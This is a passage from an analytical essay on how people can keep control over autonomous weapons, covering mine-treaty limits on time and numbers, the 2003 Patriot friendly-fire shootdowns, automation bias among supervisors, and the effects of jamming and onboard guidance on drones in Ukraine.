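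Some physical limits do not depend on position data. A gun bolted to a building can hit only what its ammunition can reach. Fuel also limits how far the munition can fly. In still air, half an hour's supply takes it no more than about 50 km, while six hours' supply could take it 600 km. A fuel limit is much looser than a perimeter, but it still holds if the software fails.

How well a timer limits an attack depends on whether its clock works and when it starts. If it starts when the munition reaches the search area, a strong headwind on the way there delays the search without shortening it, so the commander's information is older by the time the search begins. Engineers can put the timer on a separate circuit so that it keeps running if a fault freezes the targeting computer.

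A weapon with a single warhead can strike only once. To limit the number of strikes by a drone that can carry four missiles, the ground crew can load fewer, or the software can count the launches and wait for a new order once it reaches the limit. Loading fewer missiles is more dependable because it still works if the counter fails.

When the time runs out or the weapon leaves its area, something has to make it safe. Boulanin and colleagues mention stopping it, sending it back to a specific place, or destroying it. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), known as the CCW's Amended Protocol II, defines three automatic methods:

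- **Self-destruction:** a mechanism destroys the munition.
- **Self-neutralisation:** a mechanism inside the munition makes it inoperable.
- **Self-deactivation:** an essential component, such as a battery, runs out for good and leaves the munition inoperable.

All of these methods carry some risk. A munition that destroys itself over a village may injure the people below. One that neutralises itself and lands in a field still contains explosive, which a child or scrap dealer may find. Self-deactivation relies on a battery running down, which needs no command but does not happen at a precise time, so it suits mines better than a munition with a half-hour limit. Returning to base avoids these problems but requires fuel and navigation.

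When users cannot monitor a weapon and intervene, the ICRC wants it to have self-deactivation as a backup to self-destruction or self-neutralisation. It insists that these features alone do not satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. If a commander could feasibly reduce harm to civilians by using another weapon that would let her stop the strike or warn them, the law may require her to choose it, even if her first choice of munition has a timer.

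### Precedents in mine law

States have regulated how long a weapon may remain dangerous since at least 1907, when a Hague convention dealt with sea mines that explode on contact. It prohibited unanchored mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. The convention did not limit how long an unanchored mine could stay active while the crew still controlled it.

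The convention was much vaguer about anchored mines that stayed in place. The warring states promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time, which the convention did not define.

The convention applied only if every state in a war had joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty and later practice, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war. It also does not strictly cover modern influence mines, which react to signals such as a ship's magnetic field rather than to contact. The study nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law on sea mines.

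Amended Protocol II, which covers mines on land, is more exact. Aircraft and artillery can scatter anti-personnel mines over a wide area. The protocol requires these mines to be designed so that no more than 10 per cent of those activated fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

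If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be dangerous after a month, and up to 10 after four months. If 10 per cent fail to self-destruct and the backup fails independently of the main mechanism, the backup may fail in at most 1 per cent of the remaining mines, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Neither mechanism has to be extremely reliable if the two do not share a fault. If the same cold or damp disables both, the true figure could be much worse than one in 1,000.

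Hand-laid anti-personnel mines may lack these mechanisms only inside a marked area that military personnel monitor. A fence or something similar must keep civilians out, and soldiers must normally clear the mines before they abandon the area. Mines that throw fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees are an exception. Soldiers may use these without the marking and fencing for up to 72 hours, as long as the mines are right beside the unit that laid them and the soldiers keep civilians away. The rules therefore allow soldiers to use mines for longer when they control the area better.

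The protocol requires the army to record where it lays mines, how many it lays and when, but does not limit the size of a minefield or the number of mines. The ICRC cites the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions as an example of a cap on numbers. The convention exempts a weapon that releases explosive submunitions from its ban only if the weapon contains fewer than ten of them. Each submunition must also be designed to detect and attack a single target object, and must have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation.

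Anti-vehicle mines are subject to a looser rule. If they are delivered remotely, Amended Protocol II requires, "to the extent feasible", an "effective" self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup designed to stop the mine working once it no longer serves its military purpose. The clause sets no time limit in days and no maximum failure rate. The ICRC's proposed requirement for autonomous weapons closely follows this wording, although the same treaty gives figures elsewhere. By the mid-2000s, the active life of anti-vehicle mines was still among the most controversial questions for states discussing further rules on them.

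The 1996 restrictions on mines show that states can agree on numerical limits. Such limits may not be enough, however, because most states soon judged the restrictions insufficient and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

Mines also stay where they are, so time is the main thing left to limit. A 30-day limit would not constrain a munition with six hours of fuel, but the same form of rule could still apply. States could agree that no more than a certain share of these munitions may remain armed ten minutes after their time limit expires. Testers could check this by running samples past the limit, although they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a maximum of one in 1,000.

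### The dispute over numbers

No major proposal on autonomous weapons sets a maximum number of square kilometres or hours. The UN expert group's drafts named limits on area and duration without giving figures, the US directive refers to the commander's intentions, and the ICRC calls for strict limits without quantifying them.

The calculations above help to explain why. A treaty limit on search area that suited farmland would obstruct lawful attacks in a desert and permit reckless ones in a town. Suppose the commander accepts a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful strike by the munition that searches for armoured vehicles. In farmland with 2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, it may search about 26 square kilometres. In a desert with a hundredth as many vehicles, it may search about 2,600 square kilometres, and in a town with a hundred times as many as the farmland, only about a quarter of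 a square kilometre.

Boulanin and colleagues warn that it may be difficult, "and perhaps counterproductive", to express the criteria for human control in technical detail. They prefer rules about specific types of weapon, the circumstances of their use and the need for supervision, partly because such rules still apply when the technology changes. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* similarly favours a short core of clear rules from which states can develop operational details later.

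Setting a numerical limit in a treaty could also do harm. If the limit were six hours, a commander might feel entitled to use an autonomous weapon for six hours in a place where ten minutes would be too long. An enemy that knew the limit could keep its vehicles under cover until the time had passed.

An outsider can hardly verify a limit that has no number. If a munition has searched a province for a week, the army can say that the duration was appropriate in context. An investigator disputing this would need to know what the commander knew, most of which would be secret. With a six-hour limit, the investigator would need only the launch and strike times. The ICRC argued in 2024 that new binding rules would offer legal certainty and stability, but a duty to keep the duration "limited" offers little certainty if each army decides what the word means.

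This reply is strong, but a figure is easy to verify only if it describes something an outsider can examine. Inspectors could count a drone's missiles or measure how long its fuel lasts, but they could not tell from the hardware whether the crew had set the timer to half an hour or six hours. The crew could also change the setting between flights. A treaty could limit endurance instead, but that would also rule out a long-range munition whose user meant it to search for only five minutes.

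Amended Protocol II sets numerical limits but does not provide for inspections to check them. The parties report each year on matters such as the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, and they consult each other if problems arise. Even without inspections, the protocol has 106 parties, according to the United Nations treaty page *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*.

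The protocol's rules on records suggest a compromise. An army that scatters mines must record their estimated area and total number, the date and time they were laid, and their self-destruction periods. A rule for autonomous weapons could let the user choose the limits but require her to record an area, a duration, a maximum number of engagements and the time of the last reconnaissance before each launch. The weapon would log its flight. An investigator could then check whether the weapon had kept to its limits and whether those limits made sense given what the commander knew.

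A commander could still set generous limits, but she would have to commit to figures that a superior or a court could question. This seems more workable than one maximum for every weapon, and investigators could check an attack against figures more easily than against the word "limited". States could add default maximums for particular weapons and allow longer periods only under stated conditions, much as the 72-hour exception depends on soldiers keeping civilians away.

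Access to the records would be the weak point. Amended Protocol II requires the parties to share their mine records with each other and the UN Secretary-General once active hostilities end, but either side may withhold them for security reasons while one side's forces remain on the other's territory.

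## Keeping a person able to intervene while the weapon operates

A commander sets limits on area and duration with the information she has at launch. If a bus stops beside the radar an hour later, only someone who is watching can call off the strike. Even if the enemy has not cut the radio link, the ICRC holds that the supervisor needs three things:

- **Awareness of the situation:** she must know, continuously, what the weapon is doing and what is around its target.
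- **Enough time:** she must be able to override the weapon, switch it off or take back control before it fires.
- **A means of stopping it:** she needs a permanent communication link or physical controls.

To intervene, a supervisor needs information about what the weapon is about to hit, time to act, and a safe way to stop the attack. Any one of these can be missing when the other two are present. A supervisor with a stop button and two minutes to use it may see only a radar symbol on a map, with no sign that a bus is there. If she has clear video of the bus but the munition strikes three seconds after finding its target, she can only watch. If she sees the bus in time and presses the button, the munition may fall on the houses below it. The ICRC calls this last difficulty a problem of "safe takeover". Interrupting a machine at once can be more dangerous than waiting, because an aircraft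 cannot stop in mid-air, and a pilot who takes over from the autopilot without knowing what is happening may crash.

The supervisor also has to foresee what the weapon will do next in order to know when to step in. Supervision therefore cannot make up for a lack of predictability.

Even a supervisor who has all three may not use them. People tend to trust an automated system more than its reliability justifies, which psychologists call automation bias. They may also treat the machine as a legitimate authority and shift moral responsibility onto it, an effect called the moral buffer. The ICRC therefore regards supervision with the ability to deactivate a weapon as an absolute minimum, but not a complete solution.

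### The time budget

Time is the easiest of the three requirements to calculate. Suppose a radar detects an incoming missile 20 km away, flying at 850 metres per second. The missile will arrive in 20,000 / 850 ≈ 23.5 seconds.

The operator does not get all of that time. If the defenders want to hit the missile at least 4 km away, and their interceptor flies at the same speed, they must launch when the missile is still 8 km away, or 9.4 seconds before it would arrive. That leaves about 14 seconds between detection and launch. The other durations here are invented, but they show how quickly those seconds go:

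| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The radar confirms the track and the computer classifies it | 4 |
| The display shows an alert and the operator notices it | 3 |
| The operator presses a button and the system responds | 2 |
| Left for understanding the alert and deciding | about 5 |

In those five seconds, the operator would have to recognise that the "missile" was an airliner. A better display might save her two seconds. But if the radar detected the missile at 10 km instead of 20, there would be only 2.4 seconds between detection and launch. The computer needs longer than that to classify the track, so no display could help.

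The problem is worse with several missiles. If four arrive two seconds apart, the operator cannot spend five seconds on each. Realistically, she can only decide whether the automatic mode should be on, and she has to decide that before the attack.

The commander's loitering munition has much less need to strike quickly. A munition that detects a radar 5 km away and flies at 50 metres per second takes 100 seconds to reach it, and designers could make it circle for another minute before diving. The commander could lose the target if the radar switches off in the meantime, but nobody on her own side is about to be hit. The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always gets an alert, and enough time to respond, before an attack. This is far easier for a weapon that attacks radars than for one that intercepts missiles.

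### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Patriot is an air-defence system whose computer classifies whatever its radar tracks and, as MIT Technology Review describes, displays the results to the crew as icons on a screen. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

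The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The best public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for one coming directly towards them. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

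The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the inquiry. They could have prevented the strike simply by waiting, because Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

What they lacked was awareness of the situation, for several reasons:

- The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world and not just those Iraq was known to have.
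- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that its own crew could not see.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

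The crew were fully trained, but their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a US Central Command investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how the system's developers dealt with human performance, gives less than 10 seconds. Hawley may have been measuring a different interval, but he does not say so. The British board's figure of one minute seems better, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. If that figure is right, the crew had roughly twelve times as long to think as the operator in the time budget above,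 and still made the wrong decision.

After this incident, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how that precaution failed. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile with its own seeker, but found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

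In this case a person did intervene, but the control had an effect they did not expect. Ordering the launchers to standby had kept them from firing, and taking them off standby had the same effect as an order to fire.

Investigators disagreed about who was to blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that a military investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though its public summary gave no details. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who it believed had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's follow-up study, considered this hindsight and thought the crews had done what they were trained to do. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in that interpretation.

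### Rare errors among thousands of friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), an expert panel that advises the Pentagon, also looked beyond the individual crews. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But it found the operating protocol "largely automatic". That design suited heavy missile attacks, whereas these nine missiles arrived over 30 days, among some 41,000 coalition flights.

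These numbers help to explain why trusting the system seemed reasonable. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, and many of those flights probably never came near a battery. But American batteries made only 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, destroyed friendly aircraft. A crew could watch the system handle friendly aircraft correctly for weeks and conclude that it hardly ever made mistakes. They needed to know how often a track was really hostile when the system prompted them to shoot, and that rate was much lower than the rate at which it handled friendly aircraft correctly.

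The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control of major system actions, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to fix the identification equipment, share more information between air-defence systems and set up safe return corridors for aircraft. Most of the recommendations in the Ministry of Defence summary concern Britain's own forces. For example, they call for a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure and a check with a control authority after take-off. But the ministry's board also concluded that Patriot's classification criteria should have been much tighter.

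Tighter targeting criteria and return corridors are limits that people set before the weapon operates. The criteria narrow the target profile and the corridors keep friendly aircraft away from the weapon, so the operator has fewer false alarms to catch.

### An experiment on automation bias

Investigators study crews only after something has gone wrong, so the Patriot cases cannot show how common excessive trust is. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether the aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

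After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had either 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or entirely obscured. After answering, they usually received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the suggestion was correct, and whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

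Participants who received a suggestion changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the suggestion came from an AI, the rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident in the technology. Participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than 2 points.

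Changing an answer is not always a mistake, though. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given them 2.5. People who do barely better than guessing have good reason to listen to advice. The switching rate therefore measures reliance on the machine more directly than it measures *excessive* reliance. Accuracy in using the AI's suggestions comes closer to measuring good judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, it rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to learn about AI, so those with more background may have differed in other ways too.

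The task also differs from supervising a weapon in combat. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the suggestion, while a Patriot crew sees the computer's classification first. They faced an aircraft in every round, whereas an air-defence crew may experience what an American general described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". No lives depended on the participants' answers, and no superior had ordered them to trust the machine.

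A soldier who believes a missile is coming towards her may rely on the computer more than a volunteer at home would, or she may check it more carefully because a mistake would kill someone. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft, but they also suggest that future research should study people directly involved in national security. A reviewer cannot use their percentages to determine how often a trained crew would fail to notice a wrong target.

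### How many weapons one person can supervise

Participants in that experiment dealt with one aircraft at a time. An armed force that launches many munitions will want one person to watch several of them. Robotics engineers call the number of machines one operator can handle the *fan-out*. A simple estimate of the fan-out is the average interval between a machine's requests for attention divided by the time each request takes.

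Suppose each munition finds a possible target once every 30 minutes on average. The supervisor needs one minute to check each target, and the munition strikes at the end of that minute unless she stops it. By a simple estimate, she could supervise 30 munitions, because 30 one-minute checks would fill the half-hour.

But the alerts do not queue up neatly. If they arrive at random and she is already checking one, the next munition strikes unchecked. When the munitions together produce *a* minutes of checking per minute, the share of alerts that she misses is *a*/(1 + *a*):

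| Munitions | Checking needed per minute (*a*) | Strikes that go unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 30 | 1.0 | 50% |

With 12 munitions, the operator is idle most of the time and still misses more than a quarter of the alerts. She would probably miss more in combat, because an air raid could cause many radars to switch on at once. She would probably also check the hundredth alert less carefully than the first.

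The result depends heavily on what the munition does when the supervisor doesn't respond. If it waits for a reply before striking, an overloaded supervisor misses targets, but every strike is still checked. However, a munition that always waits for approval is no longer operating as an autonomous weapon.

### Whether training and better displays can restore control

People more confident in supervision can point out that the Patriot crews had unusually bad conditions. They lacked codes, communications and practice with false alarms, all of which an army can supply. Hawley notes that air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers' flight decks stay highly reliable in complex and unpredictable settings. He would train crews on difficult cases until they learn when to trust the system and when to question it. The results for the most knowledgeable participants in Horowitz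 and Kahn's study are consistent with this.

The Army's own attempt at improvement gives less reason for confidence. In 2006 it tested new Patriot software with a larger command team, which was supposed to give decision-makers a wider picture of the airspace. According to Hawley, shootdowns of friendly aircraft in the test, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". He also found that the crews had not been adequately trained for the test, so the test does not show that a well-prepared crew would have failed. By 2017, the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and was teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but it had not made the training substantially longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

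The problem extends beyond Patriot and the Army. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that after the US Navy shot down one of its own jets, a command investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. A reviewer has to judge the crews an armed force actually has, even if better training would help, because armed forces have repeatedly failed to train crews well enough.

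Hawley became more pessimistic over 35 years of work on Patriot. He came to doubt that he knew what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, because humans are poor at staying alert for long periods when nothing happens. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. He thinks a mass attack by ballistic missiles may require automated systems, and he does not oppose them. A crew that trusts the machine too little could also fail, by intervening so often that it cannot keep up.

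Strict rules also have drawbacks. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The batteries shot down no more aircraft and, by luck, faced no more ballistic missiles. Hawley considered the rule impractical against such missiles, which often leave too little time to ask for authorisation.

Without supervision, the munition that searches for armoured vehicles would on average make 12 times as many wrong matches in a six-hour flight as in a half-hour one. A supervisor could therefore replace the half-hour limit without adding risk only by stopping 11 out of every 12 wrongful strikes. If she stopped half of them, the chance of at least one wrongful strike in six hours would still be about 45 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for an unsupervised half-hour flight.

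The same supervisor would be valuable on the short flight, where stopping half the errors would reduce the chance from about 10 to 5 per cent. She might also notice a bus that arrived after launch, which no limit on area or time could completely exclude. This supports using supervision in addition to limits, and a reviewer can demand evidence of how well supervision works from anyone who wants to relax those limits. An army that claims its crews catch 11 out of 12 errors can insert false targets into long, uneventful exercises without warning and count how many the crews stop. A crew would have to stop about 35 in a row to support that claim at the 95 per cent level. Even then, people who know they are in an exercise may be more alert than on an ordinary night.

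## What happens to control when communications fail

Even a crew that catches every false target in an exercise cannot stop a strike if its command never reaches the weapon. An enemy has good reason to block that command, and a hill or a few metres of seawater can also block it.

### How a link breaks

Jammers transmit so powerfully on the frequencies a weapon and its operator use that their equipment cannot pick out the real signal. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers about the effects of jamming. Its paper *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger ones that disrupt much wider areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander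 of Ukraine's drone forces, said that Ukrainian jamming also frequently interfered with Ukraine's own drones.

Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block radio signals. Over flat ground, an operator with an antenna near the surface has line of sight to a drone flying at 100 metres out to about 36 km, but only to about 11 km if the drone is flying at 10 metres. A distant drone may therefore lose contact as it descends towards its target, when the operator most needs to see what is there. If another aircraft is available, it can relay the signal.

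Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater. Sound does, but at only about 1.5 km per second, so a command takes ten seconds to reach a torpedo 15 km away and the reply takes another ten. A torpedo moving at 20 metres per second covers 400 metres in those 20 seconds. Some torpedoes avoid this problem by trailing a wire that carries the signals.

A delay can make supervision ineffective even when the link holds. According to CSIS, pilots of small drones face delays of two to three seconds. If the picture from a munition flying at 50 metres per second is two seconds old, the munition is already 100 metres closer to its target than the screen shows. If the supervisor then needs three seconds to recognise a bus and press a button, and her command takes one more second to arrive, the munition will have flown 300 metres since its camera captured the bus. She therefore cannot stop the munition from hitting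 anyone who first appears in the last six seconds before impact.

### The picture, the command and the confirmation

Supervision depends on three messages. The weapon sends a picture of what it is about to attack, the supervisor sends a command to stop, and the weapon confirms that it has stopped.

The video feed usually fails first, because live video contains far more data than a short command. In *Eyewitness to war*, the military analyst Paul Schwennesen reports that video remains an acute weak point for both sides in Ukraine, whereas small Ukrainian drones have adapted well to interference with their control signals. A supervisor who has lost only the video can still stop the attack, but she no longer knows whether she should. She could stop every strike she cannot see, but she may be reluctant to do so if her crew has already lost ten drones that day.

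Near a jammer, the command link can fail before the video does. A small jammer beside the target mainly affects the drone's receiver, which picks up commands, while the operator's receiver several kilometres away may still get the video. The supervisor could then see a bus pull up and press the abort button with no effect.

If the operator's command reaches the munition but the confirmation does not reach her, she does not know whether the command arrived. The munition may have shut down, crashed or flown behind a hill, or it may still be searching. She has to treat it as armed until its time and fuel have run out, and she cannot tell a rescue team that the area is safe.

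### How much jamming affects weapons in Ukraine

Most of the recent evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, but much of it is based on accounts from soldiers, officials and manufacturers, not independent counts. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) draws on meetings with 28 people in Kyiv in autumn 2025, including military operators and planners. It reports that jamming constantly brings drones down, and that satellite navigation near the front is so unreliable that users say "GPS is dead". A front-line operator said his side had lost 15 small reconnaissance drones in one day. That was presumably a bad day. The researchers did not visit the front or see classified data.

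CSIS reports that front-line operators put the success rate of most missions with cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video, at only 10 to 15 per cent. Highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 per cent. The figures do not separate failures caused by jamming from those caused by pilot error, terrain or moving targets. The large gap between ordinary and skilled pilots suggests that jamming does not account for all the failures.

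Jamming also affects satellite-guided weapons, although they need no link to an operator. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports data that Ukraine's armed forces gave to researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI). The share of GMLRS guided rockets that hit their targets fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to about 30 per cent in 2023–24. In 2025 it was often about 8 per cent. Russian air defences were also intercepting more of the rockets, so jamming caused only part of the decline.

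The trend can also reverse. *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that researchers attribute the bombs' improved accuracy in 2026 to modernised satellite navigation. A reviewer who relies on last year's jamming figures could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the effect of jamming.

### Fibre-optic cables and onboard guidance

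Some drones in Ukraine unreel a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and commands, so radio jamming does not affect them. Sweijs and colleagues credit a Russian unit called Rubicon with pioneering these drones. Ukraine now also uses cables to guide one-way attack drones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russia and Ukraine both had trouble developing drones with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead.

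An army can use drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable to respond to jamming without giving up human control. The cable limits a drone's range, altitude and ability to manoeuvre, but as long as it does not break, the pilot can watch the target and change course until impact.

The other response is onboard guidance for the last part of the flight. The pilot flies the drone until the target is visible and marks it on the screen. Software then keeps the target in view and steers towards it, even if the link fails. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to focus tracking on a decent camera. The technique is useful against jammers that protect only a few hundred metres, because the pilot can mark the target from outside their range.

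In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. By September 2026 its defence ministry and Brave1, a government technology programme, were reporting a tenfold increase in AI-guided strikes since the start of the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. AI-guided strikes could still be a small share of all strikes if there were few of them at the start of the year.

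The claims about success are impressive:

| Who made the claim | Success without onboard guidance | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, after interviews with officials and manufacturers | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the guidance modules | 20% | 80% |

Azhnyuk's figures are preliminary results from one brigade. CSIS also reports that armies need only one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. Success rates of 75 and 12 per cent would mean an average of 1.3 and 8.3 drones per target, so this is probably the same claim in another form.

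An improvement is plausible because the software removes the need for a link during the most heavily jammed part of the flight. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because better pilots may have received the new equipment first or used it against easier targets. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

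CSIS's interviewees counted a drone as successful if it came within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The percentages also do not show how often a drone hit the wrong object, which a legal reviewer needs to know. The 20 per cent that did not succeed might land in empty fields or on houses.

### Drones that choose their own targets

A drone is an autonomous weapon if it is sent to an area where its software picks which vehicle to attack, but not if it uses onboard guidance to reach a target its pilot marked.

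When a drone loses sight of its target, it is less clear whether a human or the software chose what it hits. Azhnyuk's software is supposed to recognise a vehicle again after it passes through shadows or behind trees. If two similar trucks drive into a wood and one comes out, the software may steer the drone at a truck that nobody chose. To keep the choice with a human, the designer has to make the drone abort the attack when it can no longer tell the two trucks apart.

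There is little documentation of how often armies use drones that select targets themselves. CSIS's 2025 study found that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine, but it also described a Ukrainian company whose drones could follow an uploaded mission to find and attack targets in a specified zone without communications. The description does not establish that anyone has used this feature in combat. The company's software recognises infantry, tanks and civilian cars, among other things. Recognising a car could help a drone avoid it or attack it, depending on the mission.

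CSIS's 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* states that no one has fielded a drone that carries out a whole mission by itself, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Later it states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". This inconsistency may come from using two different standards for full autonomy, but readers cannot tell from the paper how many targets a V2U has chosen.

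Later in 2026, Kryzhanivska (2026) summarised a study by the Ukrainian outlet AIN and the investigative group Molfar in the newsletter *Ukraine Drone Brief*. According to her summary, Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used autonomous guidance, and some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This does not establish that the drones used over Kyiv chose their own targets.

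An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says AI is selecting the targets in practically every Ukrainian video of long-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles. But these videos are weak evidence, because a pilot may have marked the vehicle a few seconds before the clip begins. To tell whether one did, an investigator would need the drone's software settings and its log. None of these accounts includes those records for a particular strike, so the claim that drones can choose targets is much better supported than any estimate of how often they do.

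### Deciding what silence means

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do when no signal arrives. If it keeps attacking until it receives a command to stop, jamming prevents the supervisor from stopping it. A weapon that needs a regular signal of permission to continue will stop when that signal is jammed.

They must also decide how long the signal can be absent before the weapon treats the link as lost. If the limit is one second, any hill that blocks the signal for longer than that will interrupt the mission. With a limit of one minute, a munition flying at 50 metres per second will travel 3 km before it reacts. The right limit depends partly on whether the weapon is allowed to strike during the wait.

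A weapon that flies home when it loses contact leaves the decision to strike with its supervisor. But an enemy can end the mission just by jamming the link, and may follow the weapon back to its crew. Keeping fuel for the return also shortens the search. If a munition can fly for two hours at 100 km/h and its crew is 50 km from the search area, it spends half an hour flying out and must reserve half an hour of fuel for the return, which leaves about an hour to search. Many one-way munitions cannot land safely.

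A weapon that loses its link can circle without attacking until contact returns. This suits brief interruptions, but it burns fuel and gives air defences more time to shoot. The supervisor's information also becomes outdated, so she should have to look again and give a new approval once the link is back. Otherwise the weapon might resume an attack that she would by then have cancelled. Some Ukrainian drones use a related method. According to CSIS, the pilot can switch on a mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed area. The pilot then chooses the target on the far side, but cannot control the armed drone during the crossing.

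If a weapon shuts down or self-destructs when it loses communications, it cannot strike later if the mechanism works, but the weapon is lost. An enemy with a cheap jammer could destroy one expensive munition after another. Shutting down may also come too late. A munition that enters a jammed zone 300 metres from its target at 50 metres per second is six seconds from impact, and disarming its warhead at that point will not stop it from hitting something.

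A weapon that loses communications can be allowed to continue only against a target that a human has already approved. Humans still choose the target, but they can no longer call off the strike. The military loses relatively little, because jamming communications near the target doesn't stop the attack. The American directive's clause on lost communications permits this for semi-autonomous weapons, although CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days.

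How much control remains depends on the time between approval and impact. A drone flying at 20 metres per second needs 15 seconds to cover 300 metres and 50 seconds to cover a kilometre. If people walk past the target at random, on average once a minute, the chance that someone arrives between approval and impact is about 22 per cent for the 15-second flight and 57 per cent for the 50-second flight.

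American and Ukrainian companies have tested a method that could extend onboard guidance to 100 km or more, the Kyiv Independent reports. A reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle, and a cheap attack drone used the images to find the same car again. If an attack drone flew 100 km at 100 km/h, the approval would be an hour old when the drone arrived, and the vehicle might have moved or changed hands.

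The guidance can also fail even when the pilot has clearly chosen a target. In combat footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle but turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

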